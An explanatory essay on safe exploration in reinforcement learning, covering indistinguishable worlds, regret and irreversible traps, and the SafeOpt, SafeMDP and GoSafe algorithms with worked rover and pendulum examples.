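# What an agent can never learn if it never takes risky actions

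## Why forbidden actions leave gaps in knowledge

Safe exploration, a field within machine learning, studies agents (mostly robots and programs) that learn by acting and observing the results, in settings where some actions could do serious harm. In ordinary trial and error, an agent that tries an action and sees it go badly learns to do it less. This is unacceptable when the bad result is a crash or a death, so designers forbid the dangerous actions or build agents that avoid them. The agent then gets no results from those actions, so some questions about them stay unanswered however long it keeps learning.

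Each morning a driver goes to work by motorway, by ring road, or over an old wooden bridge. When she arrives, she knows how long that route took but not how long the other two would have taken. This is action-dependent feedback, which means the learner sees only the result of the action it took. Researchers usually call it bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

An agent can sometimes learn about actions it never takes. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) describes an investor who puts all his money into one stock each day and sees in the evening how every other stock did. The driver, however, can learn about the bridge from her own commute only by crossing it.

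### Safe in the end, or safe at every step

A rule against harm could require only that a driver end up with safe habits, or it could also forbid her from ever taking an unsafe route while she learns, such as one over a bridge that may be rotten. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to classify methods of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Under "safety after convergence", only the final policy, meaning the agent's complete rule for choosing actions, has to be safe, so a simulated car may crash a thousand times during training. Under "safety during training", every intermediate policy has to be safe as well.

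From here on, "safety constraint" has the stricter meaning of a condition that every action during learning must meet, not only the final behaviour. An agent under the looser rule can find out about crashes by crashing, but Zhao and colleagues point out that methods that stay safe throughout learning can explore only a more limited part of their world. Some of these methods need a great deal of advance knowledge. Others start from a policy that the designer already trusts and widen it as evidence comes in. The safely reachable set is whatever they can certify this way.

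### Two towns, one diary

Suppose two versions of the driver's town are identical except that the bridge would hold her car in town A and drop her into the river in town B. Her employer has banned the bridge, so she takes only the motorway or the ring road, and she records her routes and times in a diary. Both roads behave the same way in the two towns. However she chooses between them, even at random, and however many years she commutes, any given set of diary entries is as likely in town A as in town B. The towns are indistinguishable worlds, meaning that they give the same data under every permitted action, so no permitted learning can tell them apart.

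There is a standard identity behind this. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026) has it in a clean form, which in the driver's terms reads:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(P_A^T \,\|\, P_B^T\right) \;=\; \sum_{a} \mathbb{E}_A[N_a(T)]\; D_a(A,B)$$

The number of rounds (mornings) is $T$, and $P_A^T$ and $P_B^T$ are the probability distributions over the diary's possible contents after $T$ rounds in worlds $A$ and $B$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The sum on the right runs over the actions $a$, where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the learner takes action $a$, $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over what could happen in world $A$, and $D_a(A,B)$ is the divergence between the results of action $a$ in the two worlds.

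Every term in the sum is zero, whatever the value of $T$, because $D_a$ is zero for each permitted route, which behaves the same way in both towns, and $N_a$ is zero for the bridge, which she never crosses. If the bridge certainly holds in A and certainly collapses in B, its $D_a$ is infinite, but zero times infinity counts as zero here because the diary never records a crossing. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same sum one round at a time. If circumstances change between rounds, the same argument holds with "action" replaced by "action in a given situation".

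Because the divergence is zero, anything the driver computes from the diary has the same distribution in both towns. If her method outputs "the bridge is safe" with probability 0.9 in town A, it also does so with probability 0.9 in town B, where crossing could kill her. A better statistical method wouldn't help, because it would still have only the diary as data.

The identity also shows the effect of relaxing the ban. If she is allowed to cross on one morning in a thousand, $N_a$ averages about $T/1000$ in town A, so the sum grows with $T$ and evidence builds up, but in town B the first crossing ends the series.

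### Regret and irreversible errors

Theorists measure the loss from such a gap as regret, which is the total reward lost compared with a stated reference policy, often the best one possible. If the best choice of routes would have saved the driver 100 minutes this month and she saved 90, her regret is 10 minutes. How fast regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$, matters most. If it grows like the square root of $T$, it is about 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, so the learner is getting better. If it grows in proportion to $T$ ("linear regret"), the learner loses as much per round at the end as at the beginning. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treats slower-than-linear regret as the formal meaning of "the agent learns the environment".

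Even without a safety constraint, a learner has to give up some reward to learn. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner which does well in every world of a given class must incur regret of at least some constant times $\log T$ over $T$ steps. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) extends the bound to a much wider family of problems. The regret arises because, as in the diary argument, the learner has to keep returning to options that look worse, on the order of $\log T$ times, to rule out the worlds in which they are better. A safety constraint prevents the learner from trying the forbidden options even once.

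Some losses don't average out because they come from irreversible errors, which later good behaviour cannot make up for. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. If the robot puts the glass on the wrong shelf, it can move it later, but if it lets go in mid-air, the glass breaks. Kosoy calls a state a "trap" if reaching it forces linear regret, whatever the agent does next.

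### Heaven or Hell

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) gives a clear example of a trap, in which an agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One of its two actions leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. Heaven lies behind action 0 in one possible world and behind action 1 in the other, and the agent has tried neither action when it has to choose.

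An agent that knew which world it was in would collect $T$. Without that knowledge, all that matters about its rule is the probability $q$ that it picks action 1 first. Its expected total is $qT$ in the world where action 1 is right and $(1-q)T$ in the other. These add up to $T$, so the agent expects $T/2$ or less in at least one of the worlds. Tossing a coin gives the best worst-case result, but the agent still loses half of the possible reward on average. A rule that always picks the same action gets nothing in one of the worlds.

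This problem differs from the driver's because no action is forbidden and a single try would show the agent exactly which world it is in. But that try also decides the outcome, and the agent has no data before it, when the information would be useful. Adding a harmless third action, abstaining, would keep the agent out of hell, but an agent that always abstained would never learn which action led to heaven. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) conclude more generally in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot predict whether an untried action leads to paradise or disaster.

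This problem can also arise without irreversible actions. Alon and colleagues consider a game in which every round is separate and no loss exceeds 1. The learner never sees the loss of one particular action, even when it takes that action, whereas in Heaven or Hell the feedback comes, but too late. Suppose the hidden loss is 0 every round in one world and 1 every round in the other, while the alternative always has a loss of 1/2. Over $T$ rounds, a learner that takes the hidden action in a share $q$ of them has regret $(1-q)T/2$ in the first world and $qT/2$ in the second, and at least one of these is $T/4$ or more. This matches the bound they prove for every game with such an action.

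### Why most theory assumes the agent can recover

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. One way to make this assumption is to bound the losses. If an agent has twenty actions and can lose at most 1 each time it acts, it loses at most 20 by trying each action once, which is trivial over a million rounds. Without the bound, the agent might lose more in one trial than it could earn back in all later rounds.

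Another way to handle fatal mistakes is to reset the agent at intervals, as a player restarts a video game, so that a mistake ruins only one episode. Kosoy notes that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind, if they cover a general enough class of worlds, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep exploring at random. This is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery.

The third common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, say that this rarely holds in practice, yet the guarantees of most exploration algorithms depend on it. Their test agent, for example, can step down a steep cliff but can't climb back up. Boone and Maillard still called the assumption standard in 2025. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*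 (Hutter, 2002) shows why it is attractive. For some collections of worlds, no single policy eventually performs optimally in all of them, but such a policy does exist for a broad class of worlds with this kind of reachability.

A learner can't simply check whether the assumption holds, either. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that it has no way to know whether a state it has never visited is reachable. In the game Breakout, for example, a brick wall with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but no play that starts from a solid wall produces it. Algorithms that assign high value to states they haven't seen keep trying to reach such states.

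A less obvious way to assume the problem away is to change how mistakes are counted. Hutter suggests counting wrong decisions along the path the agent actually took, so that choosing hell counts as one mistake instead of a loss of $T$ rewards. He thinks this is fairer to an agent that had too little information, and it probably is, but it is useless as a safety standard. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in hell then counts as a success, because all actions there are equally good.

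### Smoothness

Another kind of assumption is smoothness, which means that similar states or inputs have similar results. Often the maximum rate of change, the Lipschitz constant $L$, is assumed to be known. The rewards at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ then differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them: $|r(x)-r(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$.

Suppose a baker's loaf scores 8 out of 10 when baked at 200 degrees, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per degree. The baker then knows, without trying it, that a loaf baked at 210 degrees would score between 7 and 9. This smoothness assumption rules out worlds that fit the baker's results so far but in which the score changes abruptly just past the temperatures already tried. It doesn't help at 280 degrees, where the score could be anything from 0 to 10.

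It is also a claim about untested temperatures. Loaves baked between 190 and 210 degrees can show that a proposed $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough for 250.

### Can a prior belief fill the gap?

People know a good deal about things they have never tried. For example, they can think that driving onto a rotten bridge is a bad idea without doing it. So one might object that the learner only needs a sensible prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before seeing any data.

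A prior gives the agent an opinion, but correcting it is difficult. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two worlds after seeing data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability in the first world to its probability in the second. For indistinguishable worlds that ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. If the driver starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the bridge is rotten rather than sound, and everything else about the town is the same in both cases, her odds will still be 19 to 1 when she retires.

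Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how severe this problem can be for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some prior probability to every computable world and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. For an arbitrary policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior", which puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, that world predicts the same observations as the agent's other beliefs, so its probability never falls.

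With rewards between 0 and 1 and the construction's one free parameter set to 0.1, the agent gives the punishing world a probability of about 91 per cent. It therefore expects at most about 0.09 from deviating, and it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. It could earn 0.11 for its whole existence while another available action would earn 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the result and gives no sign that anyone has since solved the problem for the plain Bayesian agent. Leike and Hutter mention that extra exploration or built-in optimism can help, but both work by making the agent try what it fears, which a safety constraint rules out.

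The objection is still partly right. Priors can rest on good evidence from elsewhere, and a prior that links actions lets experience with permitted ones inform beliefs about forbidden ones. If the driver believes that the town maintains all its bridges equally well, walking over a sound footbridge should raise her confidence in the wooden road bridge. Moldovan and Abbeel regard such correlations as necessary for safe exploration, because they allow informed guesses about places the agent hasn't seen. But crossing the footbridge doesn't test her belief that the bridges are equally well maintained, because she would find the footbridge sound whether the road bridge was sound or rotten. The relative odds she gave those two possibilities at the start, assuming a sound footbridge, therefore stay the same.

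### When permitted actions do carry information

The argument holds only if the permitted actions give the same results in both worlds and the learner has no other source of data. Often one of these conditions is false.

Alon and colleagues describe a packer who must either ship each apple or throw it away, and who tastes only the apples he throws away. He learns from the taste how both choices would have turned out, so he can learn what shipping leads to without shipping. Alon and colleagues also calculate how the unavoidable regret depends on what the learner can see. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 1,000 if every action reveals its own result, about 10,000 if the learner can see some action's result only by taking certain other actions, and about a million if the learner can never see some action's result.

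The driver might notice from the ring road that lorries cross the bridge every day. Her diary would then differ between town A and town B, so she could tell the towns apart without leaving her permitted routes. An engineer's report would also let her do this, but somebody had to test that bridge, or beams like it, to write the report.

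## A simulated Mars rover that may only visit ground it can certify as safe

A rover on Mars has to make many decisions by itself because communication with Earth is slow. Moldovan and Abbeel put the delay at 16.6 minutes, long enough for the Mars Science Laboratory, the rover they used as their model, to drive about 20 metres. If a rover drives into a crater whose walls are too steep to climb, it can't get out. So it has to learn which ground is impassable without driving onto it.

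In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) present SafeMDP, an algorithm for this problem, and test it in simulation on a real map of Mars. MDP stands for Markov decision process, which here means a set of states (squares of ground), the actions available in each, and a rule for where each action leads. They prove that SafeMDP finds all the ground that any method could certify on the same assumptions, up to a stated error. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a Markov decision process under a safety constraint. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the map, some of which may be safe.

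### A way home

SafeMDP takes part of its definition of safety from Moldovan and Abbeel, who require that the rover be able to return to its starting point. Under their definition, a plan has a safety level of 0.98 if, given its beliefs about the terrain, the rover has at least a 98 per cent chance of getting back when its operators recall it at an unpredictable moment.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of forbidden places, though simpler, doesn't work in general, because the same move can belong to a safe plan and to an unsafe one. The rover also needs to be able to tell which way leads home, not just that a way exists. If it is sure that one of two paths leads back but can't tell which, and would be stuck for good if it chose wrongly, it shouldn't set out.

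In one of the paper's small test worlds with cliffs, the ground has heights from 1 to 5, and the agent can climb only one height level at a time. Most of what it could discover lies to the east, but its way back depends on a square it hasn't seen, and one of that square's five equally likely heights would block it. An agent with a required safety level of 1.0 therefore never sees what is there, because it goes east only when the required level is lower.

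The Mars test covered an area of 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre, divided into squares 20 metres across, and ran for 15,000 steps. The simulated rover could not climb slopes above 5 degrees, the limit beyond which the real one would slip. Moldovan and Abbeel measured learning as the drop in the rover's uncertainty about the heights, calculated as entropy.

| Required safety level | Fall in uncertainty about the terrain |
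|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover could not guarantee its return on this terrain, so a safety level of 1.0 was impossible. Lowering the level from 0.98 to 0.70 made the tolerated chance of not getting home fifteen times as high, and the rover learned nearly five times as much. Caution reduces learning only in comparison with a less cautious rover that survives. The rover without any safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned least of all.

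Deciding whether any plan meets a given safety level is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that a computer can carry out, but it requires solving a large planning problem again after every step. It also doesn't guarantee that the rover will eventually explore everything it safely could.

### Safe settings next to safe settings

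That kind of guarantee came from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which looked for good settings for electrodes that stimulate an injured spinal cord. Some settings help, others are painful, and nobody knows in advance which are which. But similar settings tend to have similar effects, so a doctor can start from one that is known to be safe, called the safe seed, and work outwards. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, only chooses a setting if it can certify that the result will stay above a fixed threshold.

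They tested SafeOpt on muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, and also on film ratings, where the threshold was the average rating. One user had given *Return of the Jedi* five out of five, so SafeOpt started there. It then suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The fourth suggestion from a standard algorithm without the safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

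Sui and colleagues also concluded that a safe algorithm cannot, in general, find the best setting overall. It can use each certified setting to certify close neighbours, and then use those to certify theirs, but this process may stop before it reaches the best setting. They therefore judged SafeOpt against the best setting in the safely reachable set.

SafeOpt can jump from any setting to any other, but a rover has to drive over the ground in between and be able to leave each place it reaches. SafeMDP adds these two requirements.

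### Predicting the height of unvisited ground

Both algorithms predict heights with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole landscapes. Before the rover measures anything, the designer sets how much heights vary overall and chooses a kernel, which determines how closely the heights of two places agree given the distance between them. Each measurement then makes the landscapes that fit it more probable. For any square, the process gives a best estimate of the height and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that estimate is.

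In the rover study, the rover learns a lot about the next square from one accurate height measurement, but very little about the far side of a crater. The standard deviation of every height starts at 10 metres. With the kernel that Turchetta and colleagues chose, one such measurement cuts it to about 0.9 metres for a square one metre away, but only to about 8.5 metres for a square 14.5 metres away.

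From these estimates SafeMDP calculates a confidence interval for the safety value of each state $s$ after $t-1$ measurements:

$$\mu_{t-1}(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the best estimate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ sets how cautious the algorithm is. The algorithm uses the lower end of the interval to decide whether a state is safe, and the upper end to find places where a favorable measurement could let it certify more states as safe. It picks the most uncertain of these places, sends the rover there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement, and repeats. It stops when the uncertainty at every such place is within the chosen tolerance.

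### Three conditions for new ground

Turchetta and colleagues define how far this process can go using three conditions that a state must meet before the agent may visit it. Let $S$ be the set of states certified so far, $r(s)$ the true safety value of state $s$, and $h$ the threshold that this value must exceed. $L$ is again the maximum rate of change, here of $r$ over the distance $d$, and $\epsilon$ is the error that remains after the agent has measured the states in $S$.

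The state has to be certifiably safe. Even if the measurement at some state $s'$ in $S$ was too high by $\epsilon$, and the safety value falls as steeply as it can on the way from $s'$ to $s$, the value at $s$ must still exceed the threshold:

$$R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{s : r(s') - \epsilon - L\,d(s,s') > h \ \text{ for some } s' \in S\}$$

The agent also has to be able to get there in one step from $S$. If $f(s',a)$ is the state to which action $a$ leads from $s'$, this gives:

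$$R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{s : s = f(s',a) \ \text{ for some } s' \in S \text{ and some action } a\}$$

Lastly, the agent must be able to return to $S$, in as many steps as it needs, through certifiably safe states only. For a single step through some set of states $C$, the states that qualify are:

$$R^{\text{ret}}(C,S) = S \cup \{s \in C : f(s,a) \in S \ \text{ for some action } a\}$$

Repeating this until it adds no new states gives the full set of states with a safe way back, $\overline{R}^{\text{ret}}(C,S)$. In the NIPS reviews of the paper (2016), one referee asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs a way back at all. Without one, a rover could get stuck somewhere safe, such as the flat floor of a crater, and explore no further.

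The agent may visit only the states that meet all three conditions:

$$R_\epsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \overline{R}^{\text{ret}}\!\left(R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S),\,S\right)$$

Once the rover has measured the new states, it can apply the same conditions to the larger set. Repeating this from the safe seed $S_0$ until the set stops growing gives $\overline{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$, the safely reachable set for tolerance $\epsilon$.

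### Nine states in a row

A small example shows where the growth stops. States 0 to 8 lie on a line, one unit apart, and the agent can move both ways between neighbours. The threshold is 0, the safety value changes by at most 1 per unit, and the seed is state 0. The agent doesn't know the true values, which are these:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
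| Safety value | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Only state 5 is unsafe. With a tolerance of 0.5, the set grows by one state at a time:

| Round | Evidence from | Lowest possible value of the next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 0 | 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 | State 1 joins |
| 2 | State 1 | 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1 | State 2 joins |
| 3 | State 2 | 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 | State 3 joins |
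| 4 | State 3 | 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3 | Growth stops |

The safely reachable set is therefore states 0 to 3. With perfect measurement, the calculation in the last row becomes 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the set also includes state 4. From state 4, the lowest possible value of state 5 is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the set can never grow further.

States 6 to 8 are safe, but the agent never certifies them. If their values were −1.4, −2.4 and −3.4 instead, the three states would be deadly, yet the values would still obey the limit on slope. The agent can't distinguish this case from the real one.

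The agent doesn't even find out that state 5 is unsafe. Given a value of 0.6 at state 4, state 5 could have any value from −0.4 to 1.6. The true value is −0.4, but an agent that stops at state 4 can't tell whether a barrier or open ground lies ahead.

### What "complete" means

The guarantee that Turchetta and colleagues proved concerns $\hat{S}_t$, the set of states that SafeMDP has certified, by round $t$, as safe and as having a safe way in and out. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits a state below the threshold, and after a finite number of measurements its set satisfies

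$$\overline{R}_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat{S}_t \subseteq \overline{R}_0(S_0)$$

Complete safe exploration means that SafeMDP finds everything certifiable with tolerance $\epsilon$ (the lower set, on the left) and never goes beyond what is certifiable with perfect measurement (the upper set, on the right). In the example, with a tolerance of 0.5, the agent is sure to certify states 0 to 3, may certify state 4, and won't certify any others.

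Halving the tolerance at least quadruples the number of measurements after which the guarantee holds. Even then, the guarantee allows a small probability $\delta$ that something goes wrong at some point in the run.

It also depends on several assumptions. Each action must have only one possible outcome, which the agent knows in advance. The agent must also know how smooth the safety values are, through the slope limit $L$, the kernel, and a bound on how irregular the whole function can be. Every state in the safe seed must actually be safe, and if there is more than one, the agent must be able to travel between them without leaving the seed. Measurement errors must be bounded and average zero.

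Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent start without knowing where its actions lead, but still requires a limit on how quickly things change from one place to the next. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) criticise earlier methods for relying on known or non-random movement and strong smoothness. Their agent can handle unknown, random movement because it uses what it learns about one action to predict the effects of similar ones. But it needs to know which actions are similar, and that information also comes from outside its own trials.

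The same upper limit remains in other papers. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) applies SafeOpt's method to tuning robots under several safety conditions at once, and it limits exploration to the same kind of set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses a different rule to choose measurements, but its benchmark is still the largest set an algorithm can reach step by step from the safe seed.

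### What the agent doesn't know

Even after complete exploration, the agent in the example is ignorant of three quite different things.

The agent may not know that ground close to the margin, such as state 4, is safe, because its measurements are imprecise. Any tolerance below 0.2 would be enough to certify state 4. But if the true value of state 5 were 0.3, the agent couldn't certify it from state 4 even with perfect measurement, although it would be safe.

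More precise measurement doesn't help the agent reach safe ground beyond a barrier, such as states 6 to 8. The agent would need a second safe seed on the other side, a way to see across the barrier, or permission to take a risk. *GoSafe* (2021) describes a method for robots that can sometimes reach a separate safe region, but the method guarantees finding the best overall setting only if that setting is in the set it can safely reach.

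Finally, the agent never learns what unsafe ground would do to it. It might slide, break a wheel, or cross without trouble if the designer set the threshold too cautiously. The last is possible in the terrain experiment, which takes 30 degrees as the steepest slope the rover can climb but sets the safety threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin. A rover that obeys this rule will never find out from its own driving that it can climb a 28-degree slope.

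### The terrain experiment

Turchetta and colleagues used a 120 by 70 metre area from a satellite survey of Mars, divided into 8,400 one-metre squares. The simulated rover could move up, down, left or right. Climbing a slope steeper than 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres over one metre, counted as unsafe. The rover started on fairly flat ground near the top of the map. There was a hill it couldn't climb in one corner of the map and a crater it couldn't leave in another.

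They ran SafeMDP and four alternatives for 525 rounds each, or until the first attempt at an unsafe move:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area, without an unsafe move |
| Same safety rules, but always measures the most uncertain safe move | Stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
| Avoids steep slopes, but doesn't check for a way back | Soon got stuck without a safe path to its next target |
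| No slope rule | Crossed the edge of the crater and tried an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

A rover needs both a slope rule and a check for a way back to stay safe. The rover that didn't check for a way back never tried to climb a steep slope, but it still got trapped. The one without a slope rule did check, but it assumed it could drive anywhere, so it always concluded that it could get back.

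Measuring the most uncertain safe place is the safest of the alternatives to SafeMDP, but it wastes time on places that can't help certify new ground. SafeMDP instead measures near the edge of the ground it has certified. It still left out some safe squares near the crater, because it would have needed more data to certify them.

The proof doesn't cover this run. It requires a $\beta_t$ that grows with the number of measurements. For a 5 per cent chance of failure over 525 measurements, the formula gives confidence intervals of more than 400 standard deviations on each side, so wide that hardly any new ground would qualify as safe. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. If the Gaussian process describes the terrain correctly, the true value falls below such an interval about 8 per cent of the time. They say this choice aims for safety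 in each round, not over the whole run. They also certified moves directly from the confidence intervals and used the slope limit $L$ only to choose where to measure. The rover's clean record therefore comes from one map, with settings much less conservative than the proof requires.

The NIPS referees raised other objections. One pointed out that designers rarely know $L$ in practice and that a very cautious guess would slow exploration. The same referee added that safety often changes abruptly, for example where a robot hits an obstacle, and then no finite $L$ is correct. Another asked how anyone could choose the kernel's settings for terrain of unknown height, and how much safety depended on getting them right. The settings did need tuning, according to the study. Two referees also wanted a comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which SafeMDP was meant to improve on. These objections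 are fair, and the one about the kernel seems the most serious, because a designer who tunes the settings on a known map has information that a rover on unknown ground would lack.

### Does it matter what lies where the rover never goes?

If a rover's whole job is on the flat ground, it doesn't need to know what is at the bottom of a crater it never enters. When two worlds differ only in places the rover never visits, it gets the same rewards for the same driving in both, so the best plan for the flat ground is also the same.

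It stops being correct when the best option lies outside the certified set. Suppose that in the nine-state example the safety value is also the reward, as it is in SafeOpt, and that the agent can jump straight to any state it has certified. The best state it can certify is state 1, with a reward of 2.5, while state 8 would give 2.6. The agent therefore loses 0.1 per round, so its regret relative to the best safe state grows linearly. As far as the agent can tell, the loss could be as large as 2.1 per round, because the slope limit and the value of 0.6 at state 4 allow state 8 a value of up to 4.6.

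Sui and colleagues found such losses in simulations that ran each algorithm on 100 random functions, from 100 different safe seeds per function. On average, the algorithm without a safety rule found better options than the best one in the safely reachable set. Because safety and reward were the same quantity, those better options were also safe, but the safe algorithms could not certify them. A spinal therapy patient could likewise be left with a mediocre setting when a much better one lies beyond a painful range. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) lists "unlearnable, yet desirable decisions" among the field's challenges.

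Ignorance also does harm when something pushes the agent out of the area it knows. SafeMDP's guarantee excludes this by assuming that every move goes as planned, but real wheels slip. Imagine that a gust of wind carries the agent from state 4 to state 6, and compare the original line with another that the agent could not have told apart from it:

| State | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
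| Original line | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Other line | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

On the original line, the agent should avoid state 5 and can safely move on to state 7. On the other line, state 7 is dangerous and the agent should go back through state 5. It measures 0.6 at state 6 on both lines, so it can safely stay there but cannot tell which neighbour to avoid.

Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover measures heights from a distance, with a typical error of about 10 centimetres at 100 metres, so it can learn the shape of ground that it will never drive on. It would still have to infer from that shape whether its wheels would grip.

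## A robot that tries unknown settings with a backup controller ready

A rover that drives onto a slope to see whether it is too steep may find out too late to recover. Other machines fail slowly enough to be rescued. In a Furuta pendulum, a motor swings a horizontal arm with a pole hinged to its end, and a controller has to move the arm so that the pole stays upright. If the controller's settings are bad, the pole leans before it falls, and a better controller can still catch it while it is leaning.

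The algorithm in *GoSafe* uses this delay. It lets a robot try settings it hasn't certified, monitors the robot, and switches to a certified backup setting before anything goes wrong. The safety constraint therefore applies to the robot's physical state, such as the angle of the pole, at every moment, and doesn't limit which settings the robot can try.

### How the algorithm works

On the pendulum, a setting is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how strongly the motor reacts to the angles of the pole and the arm. SafeOpt would keep a list of safe settings, while GoSafe also records the states from which each setting is safe. For any recorded state, the robot can look up a setting that could take over there.

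The robot needs at least one safe combination to begin with, which can come from a simulation or an engineer's experience. In each round, it then takes the first of these steps that still has something to offer:

1. Expand locally. The robot begins in its usual starting state and tries settings close to certified ones, as SafeOpt does.
2. Find out where backups work. The robot also begins in other states, for example with the pole already leaning, but still uses only combinations it can certify.
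3. Jump. The robot tries a setting from anywhere in the range, beginning in a state for which it has a backup.

A robot that jumped before taking step 2 would know few states from which a backup controller works, so it would have to stop most trials early.

During a jump, the robot keeps comparing its state with the list. The backup takes over at the border of the safe set, meaning any state on the list with at least one neighbour that isn't. If the robot waited for signs of failure, even a moment later it might be in a state from which it can't recover with any setting it knows.

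If the trial ends without reaching the border, GoSafe adds the new combination to the list. One trial is enough because the theory assumes that the same setting, from the same starting state, always produces the same motion. The robot then uses the new setting as another safe seed and explores around it with steps 1 and 2.

If the backup takes over, GoSafe records the setting, the starting state and the state in which the backup intervened, and it doesn't repeat the trial for now. The setting might not have failed if the trial had continued, so whenever the list grows, GoSafe checks whether the state where the backup intervened is still on the border. If it isn't, the robot may try the setting again.

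In the hardware tests, the researchers also gave every interrupted trial a reward of 0 and a safety value of 0, and the Gaussian process learned from both. These zeros steer the search away from settings that needed the backup controller, but they aren't measurements, because the robot never observed how far the pole would have leaned without the interruption.

### Crossing a gap between safe regions

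Suppose the nine numbered states in the rover example were controller settings instead of places. SafeOpt would stop before setting 5, which fails. GoSafe can try setting 7 while monitoring the pole. If the pole stays within the angles where a backup such as setting 2 can catch it, the trial ends normally and GoSafe adds setting 7 to its list of safe settings. Setting 7's safety value of 1.6 is then high enough to certify settings 6 and 8.

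This works because settings 2 and 7 may be far apart as numbers but move the pole through much the same angles. The unsafe settings lie between 2 and 7, and the robot can skip them if its motions stay in familiar states.

On a real pendulum, the robot spent 20 rounds on local expansion and 100 on learning where backups work, and then began to jump. The backup cut most of the jumps short and kept the pole up. Eventually one succeeded and revealed a second safe region, where the robot found a setting slightly better than the best one in the first. The pole never dropped, even when the researchers repeated the procedure.

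They also ran a standard method that avoids settings it expects to fail but has no backup. In two runs, it found a similarly good setting after only 28 and 18 rounds, but failed 10 and 7 times along the way. The speed comparison isn't quite fair, because this method used a kernel setting that made it explore faster. Still, GoSafe clearly needed extra trials to stay safe, and on this pendulum it gained only a small improvement. The extra trials make more sense for a robot that would break if it fell.

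### What the robot still can't find

GoSafe comes with a proof that, with high probability, the robot never violates its safety constraint and finds the best setting these three steps can reach. That setting is the best overall only if the robot's motion under the best overall setting, from its usual starting state, never touches the border of the largest safe set the robot could learn.

Suppose the robot can learn to bring the pole back from any lean up to 30 degrees, but the best setting lets the pole lean 40 degrees before swinging it upright. GoSafe will interrupt this setting at 30 degrees every time. The robot's records would be the same whether the pole would have recovered or fallen after reaching 40 degrees, so it never finds out that the setting works. A backup lets the robot learn about untested settings, but it can't learn about states it doesn't know how to recover from.

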